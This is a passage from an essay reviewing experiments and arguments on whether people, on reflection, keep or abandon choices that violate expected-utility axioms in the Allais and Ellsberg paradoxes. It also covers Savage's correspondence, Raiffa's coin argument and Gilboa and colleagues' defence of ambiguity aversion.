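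The instructions may also have made subjects slightly more likely to choose the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained mixtures with a sample rule under which someone who likes black more than grey also likes black mixed with white more than grey mixed with white. This is an instance of independence, so subjects had seen the idea before they judged the axiom. Under a second sample rule, mixing some of a preferred lottery into a worse one improves it, and subjects were told that many people would find this rule desirable. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not introduce any of the control axioms this way.

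Humphrey and Kruse object that the experiment excluded people who rejected an axiom from the outset. Of the 1,870 observations in the laboratory data, Bayle and colleagues count 1,584 in which the subject had selected the relevant axiom. In the other 286, subjects violated the axiom about 24% of the time, so roughly 70 violations were excluded. If all of these were intentional, the share of clear cases that favoured the axiom would fall from 79% to about 63%. The exclusion therefore inflated the figure but could not have reversed the pooled result.

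Whether subjects had selected the axiom at first matters much more in the Bonn experiment, where they declined 39% of the axioms. When Herweg and colleagues dropped the cases in which someone had not selected the axiom, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. Branch independence still had more intentional violations than mistakes, 63% to 37%, but the difference was no longer significant. The two experiments therefore disagree partly because they asked different questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked what people do when they break an axiom they want to follow, while Herweg and colleagues asked how many violations of any kind people stand by.

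Herweg and colleagues define intentional violations in a way that favors finding them. A subject who declines an axiom, violates it and then changes nothing counts as violating it intentionally, while a violation counts as a mistake only if the subject actively changes something. Declining an axiom also need not mean rejecting it, since, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway gains little by selecting it. Herweg and colleagues address the worry about tired subjects by noting that people changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of intentional violations, compared with 3% of mistakes. Those changes look deliberate, but in the other 71% the person had declined the axiom from the start, and many of these cases would look the same whether the subject had thought hard about the conflict or simply clicked through.

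The two teams also disagree about wording and how many conflicts to show at once. Herweg and colleagues called the axioms "choice assistants" because they feared that German subjects would take "rule" to mean a regulation to obey. They also avoided telling subjects that their choices were inconsistent, which they say Nielsen and Rehbeck's screens did. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard their own wording as neutral, since it described controls and axioms identically and suggested no particular way to resolve a conflict. They presented conflicts one at a time to keep the task simple and to let people make exceptions. Herweg and colleagues showed all the choices relevant to an axiom together, so that a repeated violation could count as a reason against the axiom. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

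Both groups also picked lotteries they expected to cause violations, but of different kinds. Herweg and colleagues compare Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance questions to optical illusions, which produce mistakes by design. Their own questions were meant to give people a reason to violate the axioms. About half of their subjects violated dominance at least once when the display showed which number paid each prize, and none did when the same gambles appeared as plain lists. Nielsen and Rehbeck say their questions are not representative and that they do not conclude that violations in general are mistakes. The same caution applies to the 70% figure from Bonn, because the proportion of mistakes in either experiment depends on which problems the experimenters chose. Neither set of problems is a sample of the risky choices people face outside the laboratory.

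## Experiments that give people a second look without arguing for an axiom

In the axiom-first experiments, subjects saw on a screen which choice their rule implied, so it is unclear whether they would have moved towards the axioms if nobody had mentioned a rule. Some researchers have let people choose again, or shown them the same gamble in another form, without stating any principle. This puts less pressure on subjects to agree with the experimenter, but it makes a change of mind harder to interpret, because people can change a choice without accepting any axiom.

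### Choosing again

The simplest method is to repeat the question. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects faced the same decision problems in five rounds, with no new information between rounds. The number whose choices fitted expected utility perfectly rose from 74 in the first round to 123 in the last. The reported percentages imply a sample of about 308, so the share rose from 24% to 40%.

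This count includes only subjects whose choices all fit the theory, so it would rise if people merely made fewer careless mistakes. It would also rise if more people adopted a simple rule that happens to satisfy the axioms, such as always taking the highest average payment. In the last round, the choices of 60% of subjects still did not fit the theory.

Several earlier papers had subjects choose repeatedly, including van de Kuilen and Wakker's *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (2006). Reviewing these papers in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020, revised 2021), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball report that choices generally fitted expected utility better in later rounds, in some cases only if subjects experienced the outcomes of their gambles. Substantial violations usually remained. Experience can teach people something that thought alone does not. Someone who repeatedly takes a gamble with a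 1% chance of nothing will see how rarely that happens and may come to fear it less. But this lesson is about the long run, whereas Allais asked about a single choice with a fortune at stake.

In *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, Breig and Feldman (2024) let people replace their earlier choices. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions* (2019) describes the design. Each subject used a slider to choose a lottery that paid one prize or nothing, trading a larger prize against a better chance of winning it. Subjects did this for 25 trade-offs, repeated the same 25 in a new order, and could then revise 36 of the 50 choices. They were reminded of their original choice for some revisions but not for others.

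According to Benjamin and colleagues, who cite a 2021 version of the results, average consistency with expected utility rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on an index where 1 is perfect consistency. The revisions therefore closed about a quarter of the gap to 1, although subjects could not revise every choice.

Breig and Feldman define a mistake as a decision the person would revise if offered the chance. Their pilot study of 33 people suggests this definition is too broad. Reminding subjects of their original choice lowered the share of choices they revised by about 24 percentage points. So some revisions made without a reminder probably occurred because subjects failed to return the slider to the same position, and they may not have rejected their earlier choice.

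People can also reflect by writing down reasons before they choose. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 1997 paper by Sieck and Yates, who compared choices between simple lotteries with choices between equivalent compound ones. Asking for reasons reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Neither their paper nor a similar one from 1991 includes an analysis of the reasons subjects gave.

### One investment problem in seven forms

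Benjamin and colleagues showed people their conflicting choices side by side. In 2013 and 2014, they asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments. The payoffs were the amounts the students would have available to spend each year from age 65. Each student received $40.25 per session whatever they chose. The researchers preferred hypothetical choices because small real gambles reveal little about how people feel about large risks.

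All the choices came from one decision tree. In one version, an investor chooses at age 35 between $100,000 a year for certain and a risky investment that is equally likely to do well or badly. An investor who chose the risky investment chooses again at 50. If the investment has done well, the options are $150,000 for certain or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it has done badly, the options are $72,000 for certain or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

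Students saw choices from this tree in seven forms, ranging from a single decision at age 50 to a pair of one-stage lotteries. Each form differed from the next in one way that, under one of six axioms, should not affect the choice. Benjamin and colleagues had in effect split the independence axiom into these six smaller ones, because they thought untrained people could not easily judge it as a whole. Together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, the six imply expected utility for choices made over time.

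When a student's choices in two neighbouring forms disagreed, the experimenters showed both on a screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could keep both choices or change one or both. If their choices formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, they could rank the options or decline to. They went through two rounds of each kind of reconsideration, and 237 of them repeated the procedure two to four weeks later. The table gives the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred among these 237 students, before any reconsideration and at the end of the second session.

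| What differed between the two forms | First choices | Final choices |
|---|---|---|
| A later decision shown alone, or with the rest of the tree greyed out | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| A later decision made when it arises, or settled in advance | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Later decisions settled in advance, without or with the first decision at 35 | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| A plan built decision by decision, or chosen from a pair of whole plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
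| A whole plan, or the compound lottery it amounts to | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| A compound lottery, or the one-stage lottery with the same probabilities | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| All six | 22.4% | 8.4% |

Compliance improved for five of the six axioms and for transitivity, where violations fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%. The sixth axiom is the reduction of compound lotteries. Someone who makes the Allais choices can keep independence by rejecting this axiom, but few students insisted on violating it in the end.

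Roughly two-thirds of the first session's improvement lasted until the second session. The overall rate of inconsistencies was 11.0% at the end of the first session and 15.1% at the start of the second. Memory is unlikely to explain this, because most returning students faced different sums of money. Still, only a third of the students finished with no inconsistencies.

The exception concerns decisions at age 50 that students settled in advance. Students were as likely at the end of the experiment as at the start to decide differently when the form also included the first choice, at 35. (The paper's introduction names a different axiom as the exception, but its results table and discussion identify this one.) Benjamin and colleagues suggest that giving up a guaranteed income may change how a person feels about later results, so that $72,000 looks worse to someone who has turned down a guaranteed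 $100,000. But the model they tested for this effect predicts more risk-taking when the first choice is included, and students shifted toward more risk about as often as toward less.

The procedure may also have helped these violations persist. The full-tree form is compared with both the form before it and the form after it, so a student who changed a full-tree answer to match one could have created a conflict with the other.

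### Why students revised and what happened to risk aversion

Students who attended both sessions revised towards consistency in 46% of the conflicts they saw, almost the same as the 47% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. When students revised, they most often explained that they had made a mistake (46%) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38%). Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axiom. The second is weaker support, since a person could give that answer if the experiment had given them a new preference rather than helped them discover an old one. When students left a conflict alone, they said that the situations differed enough to justify different choices (57%) or that they found some of the options equally good (25%).

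Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed, to check whether people change their answers whenever someone asks. Students made these pairs inconsistent only 1.9% of the time, so they were not revising at random. But the check can't detect whether students wanted to please the experimenter, because students with that motive would also have left consistent pairs alone. The researchers concede that their screens contained hints. One screen read "but in another question you chose" the opposite, and matching options had the same letters in every form. For a better test, they propose that future experiments ask people whether they want to change a revised choice back.

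The gambles also lacked the features that make the Allais problem difficult. Every probability other than certainty was 50% or 25%, to keep the gambles easy to understand, so nobody had to weigh a 1% risk of losing a fortune. The results are good evidence that people correct many inconsistencies in their choices between simple gambles, but they don't show what the same students would do with Allais's gambles.

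On average, students revised towards slightly riskier choices. For the decisions at age 50, the share choosing the riskier option rose by about 0.4 percentage points with each stage of the experiment. But Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in their estimates of the students' underlying risk aversion. They used a standard model in which a person's willingness to take a gamble stays the same if all the sums are multiplied by the same number, and each choice reflects the person's risk aversion plus a random error.

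The estimated variance of the errors fell by about 70% between the first and last choices. The typical student had an estimated risk aversion of about 0.67, but a person would need at least 1.58 to prefer the safe options, even in the version of the tree that most favoured those options. Most safe choices therefore count as errors in this model, and students took more risks as the errors shrank. This explanation reconciles the two findings, but only by assuming from the start that the students' real preferences satisfy expected utility, so the drop in errors cannot be evidence that they do.

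### Asking people to choose as if an event had occurred

Moskowitz had already compared visual formats for a problem in 1974. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) changed the presentation of a problem to test Savage's reasoning. Savage set aside the tickets on which his choice made no difference and asked himself what he would prefer on the others. Esponda and Vespa wondered whether people violate the sure-thing principle because they don't take that step on their own.

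In their version of the Allais problem, an urn holds 1 red, 10 yellow and 89 blue balls. The standard question lists what each option pays for each colour. In the contingent version, subjects first learn what they will get if the ball is blue, whatever they choose. They then choose what to receive if it is red or yellow: $100 million on either colour, or $500 million on yellow and nothing on red. They must commit before anyone draws a ball, so the options and the timing are the same as in the standard version.

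Esponda and Vespa ran both versions of five problems: the Allais problem, the common-ratio problem, Ellsberg's urn, and an auction and an election in which one option was never worse than the other and sometimes better. In their main comparison, each of 742 people saw one problem in one version. The table shows the share of people who violated the sure-thing principle (in the Allais problem and Ellsberg's urn) or a dominance principle (in the other three). For the Allais problem, it also includes a separate sample who played for real money.

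| Problem | Standard version | Contingent version |
|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's urn | 57.7% | 27.8% |
| Common-ratio problem | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Allais problem, hypothetical millions | 19.1% | 28.6% |
| Allais problem, real prizes of $10 and $20 | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| Auction | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Election | 84.8% | 46.0% |

Violations fell by about half or more everywhere except in the Allais problem, where neither change was statistically significant. The low starting figure for the hypothetical version is not surprising, because the standard version already showed the payments colour by colour, and earlier research had found fewer violations with such displays.

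With real money, the overall rate of violations barely changed, but the Allais pattern fell from 29.3% to 10.0% and the reverse pattern rose from 10.3% to 31.7%. The main cause was a shift in the second choice, in which a blue ball pays nothing. The share of people taking the safer option in that choice rose from 29% to 60% with real money and from 29% to 51% in the hypothetical version. With the 89 blue balls set aside, the safer option looks like certain money, just as Gamble 3 did to Savage when he looked at his ticket table. But most people did not also take the safer option in the first choice, so as a group they did not reach Savage's consistent preferences.

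There is a different reason for caution about the common-ratio result. In the standard form of the second choice, people choose between a 15% chance of $4 and a 12% chance of $5.30. In the contingent form, they choose between $4 and an 80% chance of $5.30 if the ball is red or yellow, which is nearly the same as the first choice. They could comply with the axiom by giving the same answer twice, without forming any view about small chances of winning.

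Another 131 people answered both versions of every problem. In the Ellsberg problem, 37% went from violating the principle to satisfying it, and 13% went the other way. In the Allais problem, the figures were 20% and 11%. Nobody in this sample answered the standard version twice, so some of these switches may be ordinary variation in people's answers. The comparison between separate groups does not have this problem.

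Esponda and Vespa gave 71 people a third version to test whether the contingent version worked by pointing out that some payments were the same or by asking people to imagine that the relevant event had occurred. The third version stated that the choice made no difference for one colour but still asked for an overall choice. The violation rate in Ellsberg's urn was 43.7%, which was not significantly below the rate in the standard version but was significantly above the rate in the contingent one. In the election, it was 77.5%.

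Esponda and Vespa conclude that people have trouble putting themselves in situations that have not happened. Their election experiment supports this conclusion well, because the explanation alone produced only about a fifth of the improvement. In the experiment with Ellsberg's urn, the explanation produced nearly half of the improvement, going by the point estimates, but the sample was too small to show whether that part was real.

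### When a clearer frame leaves something out

If a new presentation brings people's choices into line with an axiom, their first choices may have been failures of reasoning. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong. People can misunderstand the options, judge the consequences by the wrong standard, or fail to pick the option that is best by their own standard. A presentation that corrects a misunderstanding or helps people work out what their own standard implies gives a good reason to discount the earlier choice. But a new presentation can also change which consequences people consider, and in that case following the axiom does not show that their earlier choice was wrong.

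Ellsberg's urn shows how this can happen. (Esponda and Vespa used different colours, but I use Ellsberg's here.) In the choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", an ambiguity-averse person takes the second bet because it wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls. The contingent version first promises the prize if the ball is yellow, then asks for a choice between red and black if it is not. That choice is between 30 red balls and an unknown number of black ones, so someone who dislikes unknown chances may well pick red. The share who picked red rose from 25% to 52%. But with the prize already promised for yellow, picking red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which has unknown chances. The person has satisfied the sure-thing principle, but perhaps only because they stopped noticing that the black and yellow balls total 60.

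Esponda and Vespa acknowledge that people might prefer to take every possible outcome into account. They reply that people could still do so in the contingent version, and since they don't, difficulty is the more plausible explanation. This reply is weak because the question tells people to suppose that the ball is not yellow. Subjects who follow that instruction will think less about yellow, even if yellow matters to them.

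They have better evidence from another sample, in which people faced several variants of each problem. In the contingent versions, people who satisfied the sure-thing principle in Ellsberg's urn also tended to satisfy it in the Allais problem (a correlation of 0.48). The standard versions showed no reliable positive relationship. This suggests that the contingent answers reflect a more stable attitude, though they could instead reflect a stable habit of answering the question as posed.

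Experimenters can show people both presentations of a choice to avoid deciding in advance which one is right. Benjamin and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky and by Druckman, on a medical choice that can be worded as lives saved or lives lost. When subjects saw both wordings together, the share choosing the risky option fell between the shares for each wording alone. Druckman took the choices under the combined version to reveal preferences unaffected by framing. McNeil and colleagues were more cautious, and thought that if a person chooses differently under the two wordings, those choices are not enough to show what the person really prefers.

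Benjamin and colleagues looked for a form of their investment problem in which students' first answers came close to the ones they later settled on, but found none. To their surprise, students also did not tend to revise towards the answers they had given in the simpler forms. One would expect such revisions if simple presentations revealed what people had wanted all along. Between the two sessions, 72.2% of students' final choices matched, compared with 68.1% of their first choices. This slightly higher agreement after reconsideration is some sign of underlying settled preferences, but the students reached them by comparing answers, and no single form of the question would have revealed them to an observer.

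## Ambiguity aversion after the inconsistency is explained

Ellsberg's problem, unlike the Allais problem, leaves some probabilities unknown, which gives people who make Ellsberg's choices another possible defence. They can argue that they have no grounds for a precise probability, and that an axiom requiring them to act as if they had one is too strong. If people keep their choices after hearing the objections to those choices, this defence may be the reason.

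### Ellsberg's colleagues

Ellsberg put his urn problems to economists and decision theorists and encouraged them to reconsider their answers in light of the axioms. According to Moscati's *Ellsberg 1961* (2024), he found them mainly at the seminars where he presented his paper in 1959 and 1960, and he avoided ordinary experiments because they also record careless choices.

Gerard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson followed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Others violated them with regret, including some who had felt committed to the axioms and were dismayed to find that they wanted to break them. Ellsberg wrote that people would rarely decide on reflection that such choices were mistakes. He counted Savage among those who kept violating the axioms, and added that he had been reluctant to test Savage again.

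Ellsberg gave no counts, and he was one of the violators. The statistician Harry Roberts objected in 1963 that the violations came from mistakes or misinterpretations. As Moscati recounts, Ellsberg answered that his paper was about people who did not regard their choices as mistaken. People can be wrong about whether they have made a mistake, but it is hard to believe that Marschak, an early supporter of expected utility as a norm, violated the axioms because he misunderstood them.

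The persisters also had a reason they could state. Ellsberg expressed it as a rule that combines a person's best estimate of a bet's expected utility with the worst expected utility they consider reasonable:

index = ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst case),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. For the three-colour urn, he set the utility of $100 at 6 and that of nothing at 0, took equal numbers of black and yellow balls as the best estimate, and let ρ be 1/4.

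| Bet | Best estimate | Worst case | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rule favours the usual choices, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Ellsberg imagined a defender of the axioms complaining that the rule counts the worst possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. His cautious chooser replies that he would trust his estimate "if we were betting with pennies", but that when the stakes are important he also wants to know how much he might lose. Ellsberg found neither this reasoning nor the arguments against it uniquely compelling.

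### What Savage wrote in private

Savage never published a reply. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, examined Savage's letters at Yale to find out what he thought.

In March 1962, the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti asked Savage whether he had seen Ellsberg's claim that Savage's own answers were inconsistent. Savage replied that he had talked with Ellsberg at length and found him intelligent but "quite blind about certain aspects" of the subject. He thought there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's idea but had trouble getting it clear. He did not deny having made the choices, but his silence is weak evidence, particularly as the surviving correspondence is incomplete. Zappia suggests that Savage may have found Ellsberg's violations more intriguing than Allais's, though he admits this is speculative.

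Savage was more open with William Fellner, an economist who had found similar choices using decks of cards. In May 1962, he told Fellner that Ellsberg's ideas did not improve on his own theory as a norm. A year later, he conceded that his assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain ways" but said he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. When Fellner named the sure-thing principle as the arbitrary assumption, Savage replied that he trusted he would not "be blind to a better system should one come along".

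None of these letters contains anything like the ticket table, which had changed Savage's preference in the Allais problem. He kept the theory because he had no better one. If Ellsberg's report is accurate, Savage kept both the principle and the choices that violated it, a discrepancy he had called intolerable in a normative theory.

The letters also mention an early disagreement about whether people can be persuaded to follow the axioms. Howard Raiffa had reported that people inclined to violate them became consistent when he suggested another way of looking at the problem. Fellner told Savage that he had found the opposite in recent experiments, in which many very intelligent people kept their preference after hearing an impartial account of both sides. Zappia quotes no numbers for either claim. Both may have been right, since Raiffa rearranged the problem in a way that favoured the axioms,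 while Fellner presented both cases.

### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa's best-known argument applies most directly to Ellsberg's other problem, which has two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls, red or black, in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins.

Suppose, however, that the player may choose the colour. They toss a fair coin and bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the urn holds k red balls, their chance of winning is

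½ × k/100 + ½ × (100 − k)/100 = ½.

The k cancels out, so the player has an even chance whatever the unknown urn contains. They have no reason to pay extra for the known urn. If the known urn held only 49 winning balls, flipping the coin would be strictly better, yet Ellsberg reported that many people still preferred the known urn in that case.

Moscati describes a version for the three-colour urn. It offers two packages, each of which uses a coin to pick one of Ellsberg's bets:

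| | Heads | Tails | Wins if the ball is red | Wins if it is black | Wins if it is yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package A | Bet on red | Bet on black or yellow | On heads | On tails | On tails |
| Package B | Bet on black | Bet on red or yellow | On tails | On heads | On tails |

Someone who makes the usual choices prefers package A's bet to package B's whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it seems they should prefer A. But both packages offer an even chance of winning, because each wins on exactly one side of the coin whatever the colour of the ball.

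Both versions depend on the premise that it makes no difference whether the coin toss comes before or after the draw. If the draw comes first, the colour is already settled when the player tosses the fair coin. If the toss comes first, the player then holds a bet on one particular colour, with the same unknown odds as before. For example, a person might judge bets by the worst case and think the unknown urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls. If the toss comes last, they see a 50% chance of winning. If it comes first, they give the bet on red and the bet on black a 30% chance each, so the average is also 30%.

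An ambiguity-averse person can therefore accept Raiffa's arithmetic but reject his premise, on the grounds that the bets on red and black hedge each other only until the coin lands. The usual defence of independence holds that two gambles cannot complement each other if the player will receive only one of them. This person can reply that they do, because the uncertainty in one offsets the uncertainty in the other.

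Ellsberg answered Raiffa in his doctoral thesis. According to Moscati's summary, he argued that either the coin changes the original problem and so has no bearing on it, or the preferences that Raiffa found compelling in the new problem are not compelling. The first claim is correct for the two-urn problem as Ellsberg posed it, because he fixed the winning colour in each question and did not tell people which bets would follow, so they had no choice of colour to make by tossing a coin.

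### An experiment with Raiffa's argument

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) explained the coin argument to subjects before they chose a bet. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green or yellow balls in unknown proportion. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow. Betting on white conflicts with expected utility because it would make sense only if green and yellow each had at most a 49% chance, and those probabilities add up to less than 1.

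Some subjects had a fourth option, in which a third party would toss a coin after the draw and bet on green or yellow for them. The others could only imagine a coin and then place the bet themselves. Before choosing, some watched a video showing that betting by coin toss wins half the time whichever ball is drawn. A second video, with similar wording, started from the coin's result and pointed out that the chance of winning is then unknown. Neither video recommended a choice.

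| Videos | White, no coin option | White, coin option | Coin, coin option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 58 (45%) | 20 of 54 (37%) | 14 of 54 (26%) |
| Raiffa's argument | 12 of 44 (27%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Opposing video | Not run | 18 of 44 (41%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Both | 35 of 60 (58%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 31 of 56 (55%) |

Raiffa's argument made the coin option much more popular, but it mostly replaced direct bets on green and yellow, which fell from 20 of 54 subjects to 2 of 48. The share betting on white fell only from 37% to 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The argument seems to have appealed mainly to people who were already willing to bet on the unknown urn.

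Without the coin option, 27% bet on white after hearing only Raiffa's side and 58% after hearing both, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. This fits the conflicting reports from Raiffa and Fellner. It is also a reason to be cautious about any experiment that presents only one side of the argument. In Kruse's thesis on the Allais problem, however, also hearing the other side made little difference to how often people switched.

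Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people find ambiguity aversion more appealing than expected utility once they understand the problem. Their main evidence is that the two videos together raised betting on white from 45% to 58% when no coin was on offer and lowered it from 37% to 23% when one was. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.142), and the fall was borderline (p = 0.057). The difference between 58% and 23% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they decided to test it only after seeing the data.

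That contrast bears on Raiffa's premise. When a third party tosses the coin after the draw, nobody can object that the toss comes too early or change their bet once the coin lands. An ambiguity-averse person with an imaginary coin may dislike the bet it selects and want to toss again. Even so, 23% of subjects with the coin option bet on white after both videos, and the usual theories of ambiguity aversion cannot explain that choice. A much larger share of subjects without the option bet on white. Most of them could have accepted the arithmetic but rejected the premise, or not taken imaginary coins seriously. Each subject chose only once, so the experiment cannot show how many would have kept an earlier choice.

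### Unknown urns and compound lotteries

The coin argument also relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, because the player must combine the chances from the toss and the draw into a single probability. One can also view the unknown urn as a compound lottery in which the first stage sets the number of red balls and the second is the draw. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the two stages reduce to a ½ chance of red. A person who does not reduce them may value this urn below one with exactly 50 red balls, even though every probability is known.

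*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) reports that Yoram Halevy found in 2007 that people who avoided unknown urns also tended to avoid compound lotteries. Researchers who repeated his experiment in 2019 and corrected for measurement error found that the correlation might be close to 1. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment that found a much weaker link, so the strength of the relationship is in dispute.

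They call the failure to reduce compound lotteries "simply a mathematical mistake", though a person can do the multiplication correctly and still dislike a two-stage gamble. The Cornell students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment violated reduction far less often after reconsidering their choices. If ambiguity aversion is largely the same attitude as the dislike of compound lotteries, it might fade in a similar way. But those students knew all the probabilities, so they had no reason to claim, as an ambiguity-averse person might, that they lacked grounds for assigning them.

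### Avoiding an urn that cannot be worse

Ellsberg had argued that a cautious chooser who followed his rule would not choose strongly dominated options. Jabarian and Lazarus used a problem with no coin to test whether people avoid unknown odds even when that means choosing a dominated option.

A player draws two balls from the same urn, putting the first back before drawing the second, and wins if the colours match. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, while the other holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. If the share of red balls is r, the chance of a match is

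r² + (1 − r)² = ½ + 2(r − ½)².

This is never less than ½, and it rises as the urn becomes more uneven. With one-third red balls, it is 5/9. So the unknown urn is at least as good as the known one, whatever it contains. Someone who looks only at the worst case should be indifferent between the two urns, and someone who gives any weight to an uneven mix should prefer the unknown one.

An online sample of 708 Americans, chosen to be representative in age and sex, stated how much each gamble was worth to them, with a prize of $3, and 55% preferred the known urn. Jabarian and Lazarus concluded that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake and not because it might leave them worse off.

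To check that subjects understood the gamble, Jabarian and Lazarus had one group also compare two unknown urns, one of which was bound to be more uneven. These subjects correctly valued the more uneven urn more highly, yet their preference for the 50–50 urn was as strong as other subjects'. They seem to have understood that unevenness improves the gamble, but they may not have applied this to the main problem, which required realising that an even split is the worst possible case. The experiment did not tell subjects that the unknown urn could not be worse and then let them choose again, so the 55% figure describes people who had not yet heard the objection.

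The result is still awkward for Ellsberg's defence of ambiguity aversion. Concern about the worst case can justify avoiding his unknown urn, but not this one. If the same dislike of unknown odds causes both choices, some people who make the ordinary Ellsberg choices may not be making them for the reason he gave.

### Can a lack of evidence justify the choice?

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend the violation without relying on anyone's reactions. They imagine a listener who is asked, before a lecture on "cydophines" and "abordites", for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. The listener does not know whether the words refer to enzymes or to grammatical structures. Any number the listener gave would be arbitrary, and Gilboa and colleagues think it irrational to invent one and act on it.

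They argue that rationality requires both internal consistency, which Savage's axioms express, and beliefs with some support in evidence or reasoning. Consistency is not enough, because a person who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom. The two requirements can conflict when evidence is lacking. For example, a government deciding whether to attack a country suspected of building nuclear weapons could assume a 90% probability that the suspicion is correct and act consistently on it. But if nothing favours 90% over 20%, and 20% would have led to the opposite decision, then the government's decision about going to war depends on an arbitrary number.

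One alternative is to keep to a default, such as peace, but this violates completeness. The other is to guard against the worst case, but this violates the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues do not claim that either alternative is perfectly rational. They hold that some situations have no perfectly rational choice, and that violating an axiom may then be the lesser fault.

They also think the violation is easier to accept with two urns than with one. In the three-colour problem, the shared result depends on whether the ball is yellow, which the player can check. To apply the sure-thing principle to the two-urn problem, one has to imagine drawing from both urns and consider the event that the colours differ. But the player draws from only one urn, and so never learns whether that event occurred.

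A follower of Savage, usually called a Bayesian, can reply that the government has to act anyway. Its decision is a gamble whether or not it states a probability, and the worst-case rule needs a range of probabilities whose limits may be as arbitrary as a single number. Savage took a similar view of vague beliefs, calling vagueness "a truth, sometimes unpleasant but not to be escaped by a new theory" in a remark that Zappia quotes. The reply is especially strong for Ellsberg's urns, because the player has no information that favours one unknown colour over the other, and this symmetry is a reason to treat them as equally likely. The government has no comparable symmetry to guide its probabilities for the nuclear programme.

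In his betting argument for the Bayesian view, de Finetti assumed that a person has one price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. He showed that these prices must obey the laws of probability, or someone could construct a set of bets on which the person is certain to lose. Ellsberg saw no reason to accept the single price. Zappia describes how the statistician Cedric Smith worked out the alternative in 1961. Someone might bet on sun against rain at 2 to 1, bet on rain against sun at 1 to 4, and decline anything in between. They regard sun as between two and four times as probable as rain, and nobody can trap them into a certain loss. The threat of such a loss therefore does not force a person to adopt precise probabilities. A Bayesian can still object that many real decisions offer no way to decline both sides.

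Gilboa and colleagues make a good case that evidence can be too thin to support a precise probability. Their argument applies better to war than to an urn whose colours are interchangeable, so it gives only limited support to the people who kept their choices in Ellsberg's problems.

### Is the preference more stubborn than the Allais pattern?

The testimony of experts suggests that ambiguity aversion survives reflection better than the Allais pattern does. Savage reversed his choice in Allais's problem but, by Ellsberg's account, kept his choices in Ellsberg's. Ellsberg at first expected to accept Savage's axioms whenever the probabilities were known. But after studying Allais's examples in 1961 or 1962, he wrote, "Now I am not so sure." Moscati points out that Ellsberg never revised his own decision rule, which reduces to expected utility when there is no ambiguity and so forbids the Allais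 pattern he had come to accept.

Experiments do not settle the matter. MacCrimmon, and Slovic and Tversky, also tested Ellsberg's problems, but these tests had the limitations already described for their work on Allais. The 58% who bet on white after both videos is not comparable to Humphrey and Kruse's count of people who kept the Allais pattern, because the 58% is a share of all participants, while the count tracks only people who had already violated the axiom.

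Esponda and Vespa used the same method on Ellsberg's urn and the Allais problem, and it reduced violations only in Ellsberg's urn, which suggests the opposite. But their wording may have hidden what an ambiguity-averse person cares about.

The answer may also depend on which Ellsberg problem researchers use. In *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison found much weaker attitudes to ambiguity with the three-colour urn than with two urns. A fair comparison would give the same people an Allais problem and both Ellsberg problems, show them arguments for and against each choice, and then let them choose again for money.

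## Whether persistence reflects conviction, confusion or noise

The experiments so far show whether people kept or changed their choices, but rarely why. The table lists three possible reasons for each response and data that would support each reason.

| Choice | Possible reason | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the violation | Rejects the axiom | The person can explain the axiom, declines it when asked, and violates it in the same way in new problems |
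| Kept the violation | Did not follow the argument | The person fails questions about it and revises after a clearer explanation |
| Kept the violation | Chose carelessly | The person's violations have no consistent direction, and they also keep choices that nobody defends |
| Gave up the violation | Was convinced | The person applies the axiom to new problems weeks later and declines an offer to change back |
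| Gave up the violation | Obeyed | The person accepts an argument for the opposite rule just as readily |
| Gave up the violation | Answered at random | People switch just as often when they have read no argument |

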